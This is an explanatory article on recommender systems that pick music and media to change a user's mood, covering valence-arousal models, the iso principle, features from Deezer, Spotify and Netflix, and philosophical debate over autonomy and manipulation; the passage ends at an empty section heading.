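# Recommending music and media to change a user's mood: ethics and evidence

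## How a system chooses media to change a mood

A mood-regulating recommender is software that chooses songs, films or other media to move a person's mood towards a target, such as calm. Ordinary recommender systems, such as those that choose the next song or the films shown first on a streaming service, predict what a person will like or play. A mood-regulating recommender also needs a target mood, an estimate of the person's current mood, and at least a rough estimate of how each item will change it.

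People chose media to change their moods long before software did it for them. Someone might put on a fast record before a party, or a quiet one after a bad day at work. Psychologists call this emotion regulation, which covers anything people do to change which feelings they have, when they have them and how strongly. The software takes over part of this task, and the ethical dispute is about how much of it people can hand over, and on what terms, while still governing their own moods.

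### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the general word for feeling, and it covers several different states. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviewed 207 papers and urged the field to replace its everyday vocabulary with more exact terms. It takes these terms from the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who sorts affective states by how long they last, how intense they are and how closely they attach to a particular cause. An emotion is short, intense and about something, such as anger at a cancelled train. A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and need not be about anything. A person can be irritable all afternoon without knowing why. Scherer also distinguishes attitudes, which are stable likings and dislikings, such as loving a certain band. The survey points out that every recommender already works with attitudes, since clicks, purchases and ratings record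 them.

The difference between an emotion and a mood affects what a system should play. A frown caught on camera during a phone call shows an emotion, which may be over before the next song begins. If the system treats it as a mood, it will choose an hour of music based on a feeling that lasted a minute.

Many designers reduce feelings to two numbers so that a system can compute with them. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. The psychologist James Russell arranged feelings on a plane with these two axes, which he called the circumplex model. If each axis runs from −1 to +1, excitement is positive on both, tension is unpleasant and activated, gloom is unpleasant and quiet, and calm is pleasant and quiet. Fear and anger fall close together because both are unpleasant and activated, so some research systems add a third axis, dominance, which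 is roughly the sense of being in control. Words can also miss differences between feelings. Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Emotion-aware Personalized Music Recommendation with a Heterogeneity-aware Deep Bayesian Network* that the fear of an exam differs from the fear of a bee sting, though a listener would report both with one word.

### The steps of the system

A complete system runs in a cycle. It estimates the user's current mood, sets a target, chooses items, measures the result and adjusts the next choice.

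The estimate can come from self-report, in which the person describes the feeling in words or rates it on a scale, or from affect inference, in which software estimates the feeling from signals without asking. The research systems that Jing and colleagues list use photographs of the face, smart bracelets and other body sensors, posts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, traces on social networks, and listening history. The accuracy of such estimates is disputed.

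Russo, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a music-based digital therapeutic to help manage the neuropsychiatric symptoms of dementia*, describe an app called VIBE that carries out much of the cycle. The Toronto company LUCID, to which some of the paper's authors belong, makes it for people with anxiety. The user marks their present mood on a grid of valence and arousal, and an algorithm predicts which order of tracks will best move them from that mood to a target state such as calm. LUCID used reinforcement learning, in which a program receives scores for the outcomes of its choices and learns to favour those that score well. The training data pair measurable features of individual pieces and whole sequences of music with listeners' emotional responses.

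The target mood need not come from the user. An anxiety app more or less has calm built in as its target, and a company could choose a mood that serves its own interests.

In the last step of the cycle, the system measures whether the listener's mood has changed. It can ask the listener to mark the grid again after a few songs, or it can read a signal such as heart rate. Many services instead record likes and skips, which are easier to collect. A skip is good evidence that the listener did not want that song, but poor evidence about whether the song was calming them.

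In a closed-loop system, the listener's current signals keep changing what plays next. In 2023 this was still a plan for LUCID. Russo and colleagues had asked 32 people with mild cognitive impairment or early-stage dementia to rate music for valence, arousal and absorption (how much of their attention it held), while sensors recorded their physiological responses. The team planned to use these recordings to build a system that would run on physiological data alone. Dementia can limit a person's ability to communicate, and a caregiver would operate the app, so the usual advice to ask the listener applies less strongly here.

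### How a song receives its values

To choose a calming song, a system needs a record of which songs are calming. That record starts with human judgement. Either listeners rate a sample of songs for valence and arousal and the designers average the ratings, or experts sort songs into categories.

The French streaming service Deezer used experts to label songs for Flow Moods, a feature that plays music to fit a mood the user selects. The paper *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) describes how Deezer's music curators marked thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting each of six moods, such as "Chill". The catalogue held 90 million tracks, far more than curators could hear, so the engineers trained six classifiers, one for each mood, on the marked songs. A neural network turns each song's audio into a list of 256 numbers, and each classifier uses those numbers to score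 the likelihood that its mood is present, from 0 to 1. Millions of songs that no curator had judged received six scores each, and some scored high for several moods.

To predict valence and arousal, the designer trains a regression model, which returns a position on a scale, instead of a yes-or-no classifier. Suppose listeners give song *i* an average valence of *vᵢ*, and the model predicts *f(xᵢ)* from numbers *xᵢ* that describe the song's audio. Training adjusts *f* to minimize the average of (*vᵢ* − *f(xᵢ)*)² over all the rated songs. A second model does the same for arousal. Once a catalogue has these values, a system can also compare songs by mood. The survey *Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021) describes a recommender by Rho and colleagues that predicts the emotions of tracks from their sound and uses those predictions to measure how similar the tracks are.

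Lyrics can convey a mood that the audio doesn't, as when a cheerful tune has bitter lyrics. A text model scores the lyrics, and the designer combines that score with the audio score. Deezer's 2022 classifiers used only audio, but Bontempelli and colleagues mentioned lyrics as a possible addition and cited earlier work by Delbouys and others that combined audio and lyrics in one network.

All these methods share a weakness because the mood a song expresses can differ from the mood it produces. A curator may label a ballad melancholy, but one listener may find it consoling and another may have heard it at a funeral. LUCID tries to address this by training on the feelings that music evokes in listeners, but the values may not carry over from one group to another. Russo and colleagues gathered new ratings from people with cognitive decline because an excerpt that calms a healthy listener may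 affect a person with dementia differently.

### Matching and shifting

Mood matching means choosing media that express the user's current mood, while mood shifting means choosing media meant to change it. Both can use the same estimate of the listener and the same song values, so they differ only in how the system uses them.

To change a listener's mood, music therapists use the iso principle, which is to begin with music that fits the present mood and then move in steps to the desired one. Software can follow this principle by locating the present and desired moods on the plane, playing one or more songs that match the present mood, then dividing the remaining distance into equal steps and playing a song at each step.

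For example, a tense listener might start at valence −0.6 and arousal +0.7 and want to be calm, at +0.6 and −0.5. The system has five songs, and the first two match the listener's present state. The gap to the target is +1.2 in valence and −1.2 in arousal, so each of the remaining three songs must cover a third of it, or +0.4 and −0.4. The table compares this path with those of a pure matching system and a system that goes straight to the target.

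| Song | Matching | Iso principle | Straight to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, +0.7) | (−0.6, +0.7) | (+0.6, −0.5) |
| 2 | (−0.6, +0.7) | (−0.6, +0.7) | (+0.6, −0.5) |
| 3 | (−0.6, +0.7) | (−0.2, +0.3) | (+0.6, −0.5) |
| 4 | (−0.6, +0.7) | (+0.2, −0.1) | (+0.6, −0.5) |
| 5 | (−0.6, +0.7) | (+0.6, −0.5) | (+0.6, −0.5) |

The matching system and the one that follows the iso principle both play tense music for the first two songs, so a listener could not tell them apart until the third.

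A catalogue may not have a song at exactly (−0.2, +0.3), so the system looks for the nearest one. A song at (−0.1, +0.4) is 0.14 away in straight-line distance, and one at (−0.5, +0.1) is 0.36 away. The system picks the closer song unless the listener is known to dislike it, in which case the designer has to decide how much mood accuracy to give up for taste.

Suppose the system asks again after song 3 and the listener marks (−0.5, +0.6), so their mood has hardly changed. The remaining gap is +1.1 and −1.1. The system can cover it in the two songs left, with song 4 at (+0.05, +0.05) and song 5 at the target, or it can keep roughly the old pace and add a song. Without the second measurement, it would have played song 4 as planned, and the music would have moved further from the listener's mood. The arithmetic assumes that a mood follows the music along a straight line, which it may not. VIBE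 is based on the iso principle but learns its sequences from listeners' responses, so its path need not be straight. Trials are needed to find out whether the gradual route works better than the direct one.

Most research systems have been built for a simpler task than changing a mood. Jing and colleagues sort them into two groups. Emotion-matching methods compare the listener's emotion with the mood of the music and recommend the most similar music. Emotion-as-a-feature methods feed the emotion into a model along with other information about the listener, such as listening history, and the model predicts how the listener will rate each song. Seven of the ten most recent systems in their table belong to the matching group. Their definition of matching also covers giving joyful music to a listener who wants to be happy, but the common procedure is to look for similarity.

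Matching music to a mood is difficult even when that is the only goal, because people in the same mood want different music, and the same person's preference can change from day to day. To allow for this, Jing and colleagues built a model that groups users by listening history and learns each group's preferences separately. They tested it on 154,742 listening events from 15,233 people who had reported an emotion before choosing a song, and it outperformed the earlier methods. Their main measures assess how well a model predicts which song the person picked, not how the person felt afterwards, so a model could score very well without making its listeners feel better.

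### What the services offer

The large services often describe their features in terms of mood, but the features do less than this language suggests, according to the companies' own accounts and press coverage.

| Feature | Asks or infers | Matches or shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, Flow Moods | Asks: six moods on a wheel | Matches the mood selected |
| Spotify, daylist | Infers from habits at that hour and weekday | Matches usual listening |
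| Spotify, Prompted Playlist | Asks: a request in the user's own words | Either, as the request specifies |
| Netflix, AI Discover | Asks: a choice of themes | Some themes name a wanted feeling |

Deezer released Flow Moods in October 2021, after users had complained that its ordinary Flow playlist played songs at the wrong time, such as calming music on a Friday night out. The user now picks "Chill", "Focus", "Melancholy", "Motivation", "Party" or "You & Me", and the system finds songs close to the user's taste and discards those whose score for that mood falls below a fixed threshold. Bontempelli and colleagues present the choice as the user's current mood, but they acknowledge that their definition of mood is broad and includes activities. Deezer's own descriptions are also inconsistent, since "Melancholy" is described for someone who already has the blues and "Motivation" for someone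 who needs a nudge and so isn't yet motivated. A tense listener who picks "Chill" is therefore asking for a mood change by the direct route, although the system only matches songs to a label. It doesn't record the listener's mood before or after, so its data can't be used to tell whether it matched a mood or changed one. The feedback it uses consists of likes, skips and exclusions. *Text2Playlist* (Delcluze and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool Deezer has since added, which turns an idea the user types into a personal playlist.

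Spotify's daylist is the only one of the four features that does not ask users about their mood. It reached English-speaking markets in September 2023 and every Spotify market a year later, according to MacRumors' *Spotify Globally Rolls Out 'Daylist' Playlists That Adapt to Your Listening Habits* (2024). Spotify's announcement said that people's moods and music both change through the day, but the playlist follows only the music. It gathers the niche genres that a user tends to play at a given time or on a given weekday, and each version gets a playful title, such as "happy dance", an example from Engadget's *Spotify's latest playlist auto-adapts to your day*. The daylist therefore infers little about how the user feels. On the method Spotify describes, a user who has just had bad news on a Monday evening would get their usual Monday evening music. Still, some listening habits are ways of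 regulating mood. Someone who plays quiet piano at eleven every night in order to sleep will find quiet piano in the daylist at eleven, so the system repeats the listener's own method of changing their mood without representing mood at all.

Spotify's Prompted Playlist lets users describe the music they want, then builds a playlist from the request, their entire listening history and current trends. Users can edit the request at any time, and each song comes with a line explaining why it was included. Spotify tested the feature in New Zealand from December 2025, then extended it to paying users in the United States and Canada, and by 23 February 2026 to Australia, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In one sample request from Spotify's *Prompted Playlist in Beta Coming to Premium Listeners in More Markets*, the listener states the mood change they want by asking for "mood-boosting indie-pop"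 before an evening with friends. Kerns (2026) reports in *Spotify's getting a cool new feature for runners* that a later offshoot for runners limits the request to settings, with users starting from one of 25 presets and adjusting the type of music, the length and the tempo.

Netflix began testing AI Discover with a small group of American subscribers in November 2026. This tab in the television app offers themes, each with a preview clip. Cobb (2026), in *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App*, gives "Scare Me", "Family Movie Night" and "Quick Watches" as examples, so only some themes are based on feeling. WebWire's *Netflix launches AI-powered discovery trial* describes themes such as "Something Light" as matching how users want to feel, and adds that others may reflect what the user has watched lately. Choosing "Scare Me" tells the system how a user wants to feel, but not how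 they feel now. Netflix says the system responds in real time to what members tell it, as Moss (2026) reports in *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch*, but members can only give feedback about titles, by keeping one, asking never to have it suggested again, or asking for something different.

None of the four is publicly known to estimate a bad mood without asking and then steer the user out of it. Their products may have features that the companies' accounts omit, and Deezer withheld the exact input data and playlist algorithm behind Flow as confidential. There is also little evidence that laboratory systems or wellness apps combine inference with mood shifting. Most research systems that infer a mood then match it, and VIBE, which does shift moods, asks users for their starting mood. The two functions mostly exist in separate systems, but LUCID's plan for dementia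 care shows how a developer could join them.

People disagree about whether systems that recommend media to change a mood respect a user's autonomy, meaning the capacity to govern one's choices and states by reasons and wishes one accepts as one's own. Supporters hold that these recommendations extend what people already do with music and can help them reach states they want. Opponents consider them a form of manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. Others accept them only if the user names both the mood and the goal. Much of the disagreement depends on four factual questions: whether a system can tell how someone feels, whether choosing media by mood improves mood in controlled trials, what happens in everyday use, and whose goal the system serves.

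## The case for mood-regulating recommendation

### A practice people already have

Supporters of mood-regulating recommenders start from the fact that listeners already use music to change their own moods. For her book *Music in Everyday Life* (2000), the sociologist Tia DeNora interviewed women in Britain and the United States about how they used music. Over half of the 56 women, aged 18 to 78, described acting as "DJs" to themselves, as DeNora (2007) recalls in *Health and Music in Everyday Life*. Becky, aged 26, put on something lively before family gatherings she wasn't looking forward to. Another woman calmed herself before going out by sitting in a rocking chair between her stereo speakers and playing music that reminded her of her father at the piano.

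These women knew how they felt and how they wanted to feel, and they picked music to get there. A mood-regulating recommender picks the music for the listener. Supporters argue that because the goal is already the listener's own, the software helps with a practice the listener endorses. The practice is also common. In a 2023 survey across 26 countries, reported in IFPI's *Global Music*, 71% of people said music was important to their mental health, though IFPI represents the recording industry and has an interest in that answer.

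People can also get better at this practice with outside help. DeNora describes a study by Kari Batt-Rawden, who interviewed 22 Norwegians with chronic illnesses eight times over a year. The participants chose songs for shared CDs, so each heard music that strangers had picked. They learned to use music in place of sleeping tablets or to lift low moods. One woman who had recovered from depression said she had regained control of her life. Other people's selections seem to have given these listeners more control over their moods.

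Batt-Rawden, however, was teaching a skill that a recommender may replace. DeNora also insists that the music's effects never came from the music alone, but depended on memories, the setting and active listening, as with the woman who arranged her chair and speakers and did nothing else while the record played. Most of that is missing when a playlist starts by itself while someone answers email. The argument from existing practice therefore best supports software that picks the songs and leaves the rest to the listener.

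David Hesmondhalgh, who studies the media and music industries, thinks DeNora's picture is too cheerful. In *Towards a Critical Understanding of Music, Emotion and Self-Identity* (2008), he accepts that people use music in the ways she describes, but notes that her interviewees seem to have been mostly white, middle-class, educated women. He also doubts that managing one's own emotions is always healthy, because employers and other powerful interests can use it for their own purposes. He cites the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's study of airlines that trained flight attendants to feel the friendliness they displayed. Becky's use of lively records was a little like this, since she played them to produce the mood that a family occasion demanded. People's use of music to regulate their moods doesn't show that they endorse every mood they aim for, so supporters of mood-regulating recommendation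 need a separate account of endorsement.

### Effort and access

Choosing music takes effort, and supporters argue that low mood makes this harder. Research on depression offers some evidence for their view. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* summarises earlier findings that depressed people still enjoy pleasant experiences fairly normally in the moment, but are worse at making decisions and at learning what will be rewarding. A depressed person might therefore enjoy a song they would never have got round to choosing.

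Experiments measure this by offering people rewards for mental work. In one common task, the n-back, participants watch a series of items and judge whether each one matches the item shown *n* steps earlier, so a higher *n* makes the task harder. In *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting*, rewards lost value faster for people with depression as the work became harder. Depressed participants valued a reward for the easy 1-back about as much as other participants valued one for the very hard 6-back.

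People may avoid effort because of tiredness more than sadness. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* compared people with major depression and healthy volunteers, and found that fatigue explained avoidance of demanding options better than either the diagnosis or the severity of the depression. If so, the argument applies to anyone who is worn out, even in a good mood. It is still an inference, because these experiments used memory tasks and didn't test choosing music. A saved playlist also removes most of the effort, so a recommender is useful only if it offers more variety or a closer fit to the listener's mood at the time.

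The access argument is that mood-regulating recommendation could reach people with anxiety or depression who can't get music therapy. Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression*, count about 11,000 board-certified music therapists in the United States. About 60 million American adults have clinically significant anxiety or depression in a given year. If each therapist sees 30 patients a week, they treat 330,000 people, or 0.55% of the potential demand. This estimate is somewhat low because it treats one week's patients as the whole year's. If patients stayed for 12 weeks each, the same therapists could treat about 1.4 million people a year, which is still only 2.4%. Cost is another barrier, since a therapist costs $119 an hour and an app costs $5 to $20 a month.

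For most of these people the alternative to an app is no music therapy at all, so supporters say that an app need not match a therapist to be worth having. But it does have to work, and Venkatesan and colleagues, who examined 22 commercial products, concluded that the evidence was too limited to judge their effectiveness in the real world. Their caution is somewhat more credible because Venkatesan works at Universal Music Group, a record company that could profit from such products. The access argument also applies only to people with an unmet need for treatment, so it doesn't justify adjusting the moods of every subscriber to a streaming service.

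### Endorsement and delegation

Hierarchical accounts of autonomy offer a test for whether a wish is a person's own, based on the person's desires about their desires. Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XII*, define a first-order desire as a desire for anything other than a desire, and a second-order desire as a desire for a desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and if they wish they didn't want one, that wish is a second-order desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later philosophers took up his account as a model of autonomy (Christman 2020, *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

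For a mood, the test is whether the person endorses, on reflection, the wish that produced it. Although choosing music to bring about a mood is an action, the mood itself isn't, so this stretches Frankfurt's account somewhat.

Suppose a nurse often comes home low after a late shift, plays the same bleak album until midnight and regrets it the next day. On a free Sunday she sets a rule in a music app. Whenever she marks her mood as low in the evening, the app should play forty minutes of music that ends calmly, leave out anything she associates with her divorce, and stop if she presses a button. On Wednesday evening she marks her mood as low, and the app starts to play.

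She has two first-order desires that evening, one for the bleak album and one to feel calmer. On Sunday she decided which one she wanted to act on, and the rule applies that decision. If she becomes calm, her calm comes from a wish she endorsed when she was able to think about it. By the hierarchical test, the mood is as much her own as if she had chosen every song.

Gerald Dworkin's hierarchical account of autonomy at first required people to identify with the desires that move them. He later dropped that requirement and asked for, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with those desires. In this later sense, the nurse may follow her rule for months without thinking about it and still be autonomous, provided she can ask herself whether she still wants it. An app that hides the rule in a menu, or changes it without telling her, makes that question harder to ask.

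She can also have good reason to go against her own rule. Suppose a patient she was fond of dies on Wednesday, and she thinks sad music is right for that evening. The rule now works against a wish she endorses, but she can turn it off with the stop button. A rule that locked her out of her sad albums would fail the test even though she had set it herself.

Philosophers have long objected that such accounts lead to a regress. If a first-order desire becomes the nurse's own only when a second-order desire backs it, the second-order desire seems to need a third, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, focus on how a person's desires fit together, while procedural accounts, such as Dworkin's and Christman's, focus on how the person came to endorse them. The difference matters if the nurse's wish to be calm every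 evening grew out of months of prompts from the app, because her desires might fit together perfectly and still have a doubtful history. Christman also notes that, on procedural accounts, endorsement doesn't count if it happens in conditions that effectively prevent reflection. The nurse can easily reflect when she sets a rule on a quiet Sunday, but perhaps not when she taps "agree" at midnight to make the music start.

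In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister lists several forms of endorsing a desire, including wanting to have it, taking it to be a reason for acting, and simply not feeling alienated from it. Killmister argues that all such theories have trouble with some kinds of people, and that two distinct forms of endorsement contribute to autonomy. The nurse might fully want to be calm and yet feel that the calm, when it comes, has little to do with her. Supporters can reply that a drink or a hot bath may feel the same way, and that few people would think a bath threatens autonomy.

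### Feelings that depend on surroundings

The theory of affective scaffolding supports the comparison with a bath. In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger argue that objects, places and other people normally support feelings, much as notebooks and calendars support memory. They cite the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann, who studied handbags and found that women carried charms, photographs and old letters that steadied or cheered them, including one woman who compared leaving her bag at home to losing a limb.

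Colombetti and Krueger describe scaffolds by their degree of trust and individualization. Trust is a person's confidence that something will have a certain effect on their feelings. It is low for an occasional holiday and high for a playlist that someone uses every morning to wake up. Individualization is the degree to which the scaffold and its user have adapted to each other, as a professional musician and her instrument do over years of practice. Trust and individualization tend to increase together, because people adapt the things they rely on and then rely on them more.

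If Colombetti and Krueger are right, the complaint that a mood isn't really the listener's own because software helped to produce it is too broad. It would also apply to moods that depend on coffee, a favourite sweater or the company of friends, and few moods would then count as a person's own. Supporters can say that a playlist is one more scaffold, and that people have always used music to help regulate their moods. Colombetti and Krueger write of delegating the regulation of some features of emotion to music.

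Playlists also differ from most scaffolds in how they adapt to a person. A musician shapes her relationship with her instrument by playing it, and she can feel that relationship change. A recommender adapts through calculations that the listener doesn't see and that the company can alter overnight. Colombetti and Krueger place addiction at the far end of the scale of trust, where a person regards something as indispensable for a certain feeling, and they admit that the border between healthy reliance and addiction is fuzzy. Their theory explains why a mood that depends on outside support can be ordinary, but it doesn't show that every support is good for the person who relies on it.

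### Influence without reasons

Supporters have a further argument, aimed at the charge that these systems bypass their users' reason. It runs as follows:

1. Music changes people's moods largely without giving them reasons to feel differently.
2. It does this even when they choose the music themselves.
3. People who use music on themselves in this way don't violate their own autonomy.
4. So the fact that an influence bypasses reason cannot, by itself, make a recommendation wrong.

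Much of the support for the first two steps comes from research on the body. Krueger, in *Music as affective scaffolding*, cites studies showing that the brain's motor system helps to process rhythm, and that listeners spontaneously move and make facial expressions in time with expressive music. These responses feed back into what the listener feels. Bueno and Williges, in *How Does Music Arouse Emotions?*, contrast this picture with the view of the philosopher Peter Kivy, who held that music expresses emotion through features such as melody and rhythm without involving genuine bodily feelings. But arguments for or against using music to regulate mood would have little point if music didn't move people.

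The argument supports a system that the listener has authorised, but leaves open whether a system may change the mood of someone who never agreed to it. Taking a sleeping pill is not wrong, but slipping one into a guest's drink is, even though the pill acts on both bodies in the same way. An opponent can say that the second act is wrong because it bypasses another person's reason. However, an anaesthetist also bypasses a patient's reason, and does no wrong if the patient has agreed.

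Krueger's examples point the same way. Mourners at many African American funerals in the Southern Baptist tradition begin with sorrowful hymns and move on to fast praise songs, and the music helps carry them from grief to celebration. American interrogators have played music at punishing volume for hours or days to break down prisoners. Krueger attributes both effects to the body's tendency to synchronize with music, and calls the first voluntary offloading and the second involuntary. The volume and duration make the interrogations cruel in themselves, so the two cases differ in more than consent. A milder involuntary case is background music in shops, which affects what customers buy and how much they will pay, often without their noticing.

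People who choose their own music also use reason earlier, when they decide what to play. The record gives Becky no reason to feel lively, but she has a reason for putting it on. Listeners who delegate the choice can still act on their own reasons at another point, as the nurse did when she set her rule. If an app detects a low mood and starts to lift it unasked, the listener's reasons play no part. Whether that is manipulation depends on what else manipulation requires, which philosophers dispute.

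### Friends, radio hosts and therapists

Some critics would reject even the nurse's rule, because choosing is itself an exercise of autonomy. People can find out what they feel by looking for a song. Latoya, a 19-year-old whom DeNora interviewed, would try a fast track, notice that it was "too chaotic" for her just then and put on something slow. She learned something about her mood from the song she rejected. A listener who never makes such choices may get worse at recognizing her moods, and a rule set days earlier can't replace what she would have learned by choosing.

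Supporters reply that people hand over such choices all the time. They let a friend pick the records, leave the radio on, or ask a therapist what to listen to. A questionnaire in *Music listening patterns and their associations with mood regulation* lists the participant's own playlist, an algorithm's recommendation, a friend or other person, and the radio as possible sources of the music. *Emotion Detection and Music Recommendation System* (2025) directly compares its software to a friend, presenting it as a companion and likening a sad song in a sad mood to a friend's empathy. On this view, people exercise autonomy in deciding what to delegate, to whom, and when to take it back. Latoya's case still counts against handing over everything, since people who no longer notice their own moods can't easily tell when to take the choice back.

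The comparison is fair but limited, because the people on the list differ from one another and a recommender can have a combination of features that none of them has.

| Who chooses | Listeners reached | Private knowledge of each listener | Adjusts to each listener | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | A few | Often a great deal | Yes | Mostly the listener's |
| Radio host | Thousands or more | Almost none | No | The audience's, the station's and often advertisers' |
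| Music therapist | About 30 a week | A great deal, in confidence | Yes | The patient's, as a professional duty |
| Recommender | Up to many millions | Potentially a great deal | Potentially without pause | The listener's and the company's |

Scale makes mistakes harder to contain. A friend who wrongly thinks a song is soothing may spoil one person's evening, but a service that mislabels the song or sets the wrong target mood can affect every subscriber at once. Radio also reaches many people, but they all hear the same programme and can complain about it together. A personal playlist has only one listener, so nobody else can notice a pattern.

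Private data can improve recommendations meant to regulate mood. *MeloTune* (2026), which describes a system for choosing music proactively, points out that a loud track may barely stir a listener who has heard it hundreds of times, while a fairly quiet funeral march can arouse intense grief. A system has to learn how a particular person reacts from records of their responses. The same records can also reveal when that person is easiest to influence. *From knowing too little to knowing too much* examines systems that could use emotion recognition to predict people's feelings and behaviour in order to influence them, and argues that this can become manipulation. MeloTune learns on the listener's own device, which can limit who sees the data but doesn't change how much of it the software can use to pick the next song.

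Therapists also adjust constantly, so adjustment isn't a problem in itself. Colombetti and Krueger give a darker example from the anthropologist Natasha Schüll's research on gambling machines. Newer machines adjust their payouts to each customer's style of play, and gamblers describe entering a "zone" in which the machine feels like part of them. These machines are excellent scaffolds if judged by trust and individualization. A close and effortless fit between a listener and a playlist is therefore poor evidence that the playlist is good for the listener.

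The last problem, divided loyalty, weakens the comparison most because it determines how a company will use its reach, its data and its power to adjust. In *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies*, Spurrett argues that some technologies that affect feelings function to harm or manipulate their users. His opening example is the cigarette. A music service can have mixed motives without having such a function. If it earns more when people listen for longer, it has a reason to keep the nurse listening after she is calm, when a friend would tell her to go to bed.

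Supporters can answer that services should accept duties like a therapist's. According to *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), clinical algorithms for emotion regulation must minimise bias, promote the user's autonomy and confidentiality, and be clinically effective. However, services offer most playlists as entertainment, and a company that makes no clinical promises can decline these duties.

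## The case against mood-regulating recommendation

Opponents of mood-regulating recommenders can accept that people use music to change their own moods and still object to a company doing it to them. Some call the practice manipulation. Others argue that unpleasant moods can be worth having, or worry about who ends up shaping what people feel.

### A sad listener

Tom comes home sad and asks his smart speaker for music. The service detects sadness in his voice and plays cheerful songs without telling him why. An hour later he feels better and thinks supper is the reason.

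Amazon has patented part of what this case requires. *How do you solve a problem like Alexa?* (Atabey, Schafer and Urquhart, 2023) describes a patent on estimating a speaker's emotional state from vocal features such as pitch, with categories that include happy, sad, stress and boredom. A patent doesn't show that a company uses the method, or that the method works. Even if it does work, whether the service has manipulated Tom depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers disagree about.

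*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Tom can hear that the songs are cheerful but can't tell that his own voice triggered them.

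Susser and colleagues' closest example is a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative. But the psychiatrist wants people to decide to book an appointment. Tom's service has so far changed only his mood, which isn't a decision, so on a strict reading their definition of manipulation doesn't cover his case.

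In practice, a mood can easily lead to a decision. Atabey and colleagues cite research in which happy people judged probabilities more optimistically and sad people more pessimistically. They suggest that a system could use music to make shoppers more hopeful about their finances just before a purchase, or play patriotic songs to voters on election day. If the service cheers Tom up so that he will buy something or keep listening, the definition fits his case well.

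Good intentions wouldn't excuse the service either. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it helps them reach their own goals, because they can no longer understand their own behaviour. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. Tom isn't suspicious, but only because he believes a wrong explanation.

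### When the designers' standards matter

Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, does not treat secrecy as essential to manipulation. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that one person can adjust in another. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the influencer considers its ideal setting. Noggle uses the influencer's standards because he wants manipulation to resemble lying. People lie when they assert something they disbelieve, even if it turns out to be true.

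On this account, whether the designers manipulate Tom depends on what they believe. If they believe his sadness is out of proportion and a brighter mood would suit his life better, they haven't manipulated him. Noggle calls such influence "non-rational counselling" and gives the example of a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient believes. But the designers are manipulating listeners if they know that many sad listeners are in mourning, think mourning is appropriate, and cheer them up anyway because cheerful people listen for longer. They are then trying to produce a feeling they consider wrong for the situation.

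This account excuses too much. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone, although the advertiser may do wrong in other ways. A music company may not have a sincere view at all. Its engineers might train a model to raise mood scores without asking whether anyone's sadness is appropriate. They can't intend to move Tom away from an ideal they have never considered, so on this account they don't manipulate him.

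### Influence that ignores reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation, in *(Online) Manipulation*, covers those engineers. On his account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they disregard whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for it. Because the definition includes feelings, it applies in Tom's case even if he makes no decision. The service chose the songs because such songs lift people's moods, and would have chosen them even if he had nothing to be cheerful about.

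A song can sometimes show a listener a reason to do something. If the service played a song that Tom used to sing with an old friend in order to remind him that he could ring that friend, the recommendation would pass Klenk's test, but few systems select songs for that purpose.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaced his term "carelessness" with "indifference" because a manipulator may plan very carefully. He also argued that a system can be manipulative because of its function, whatever its makers intended. One of his examples is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which optimizes for a goal without aiming to show viewers why they should watch. His argument also fits music services, where a trained model picks Tom's songs and no employee thinks about him.

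Klenk's account makes manipulation a very broad category. It includes a friend who puts on a lively record to cheer Tom up, because the friend also ignores Tom's reasons. It arguably includes the app that calms the nurse after a late shift, although she set the rule herself. Klenk accepts this breadth because he doesn't treat "manipulative" as a synonym for "wrong". He suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents use it on young children. His account gives the clearest verdict on Tom's case, but it helps the least in deciding whether anyone wronged him.

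The accounts lead to different conclusions when the designers' motives and openness vary. In the disclosed versions below, the service tells Tom before the music starts that he sounds sad, what it will play and why.

| Version of the case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret; designers think his sadness is out of proportion and want to relieve it | Only if it steers a decision | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
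| Secret; designers think his sadness is appropriate but want him to keep listening | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Disclosed; designers want to relieve sadness they think is out of proportion | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Disclosed; designers think his sadness is appropriate but want him to keep listening | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

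### Whether telling the listener is enough

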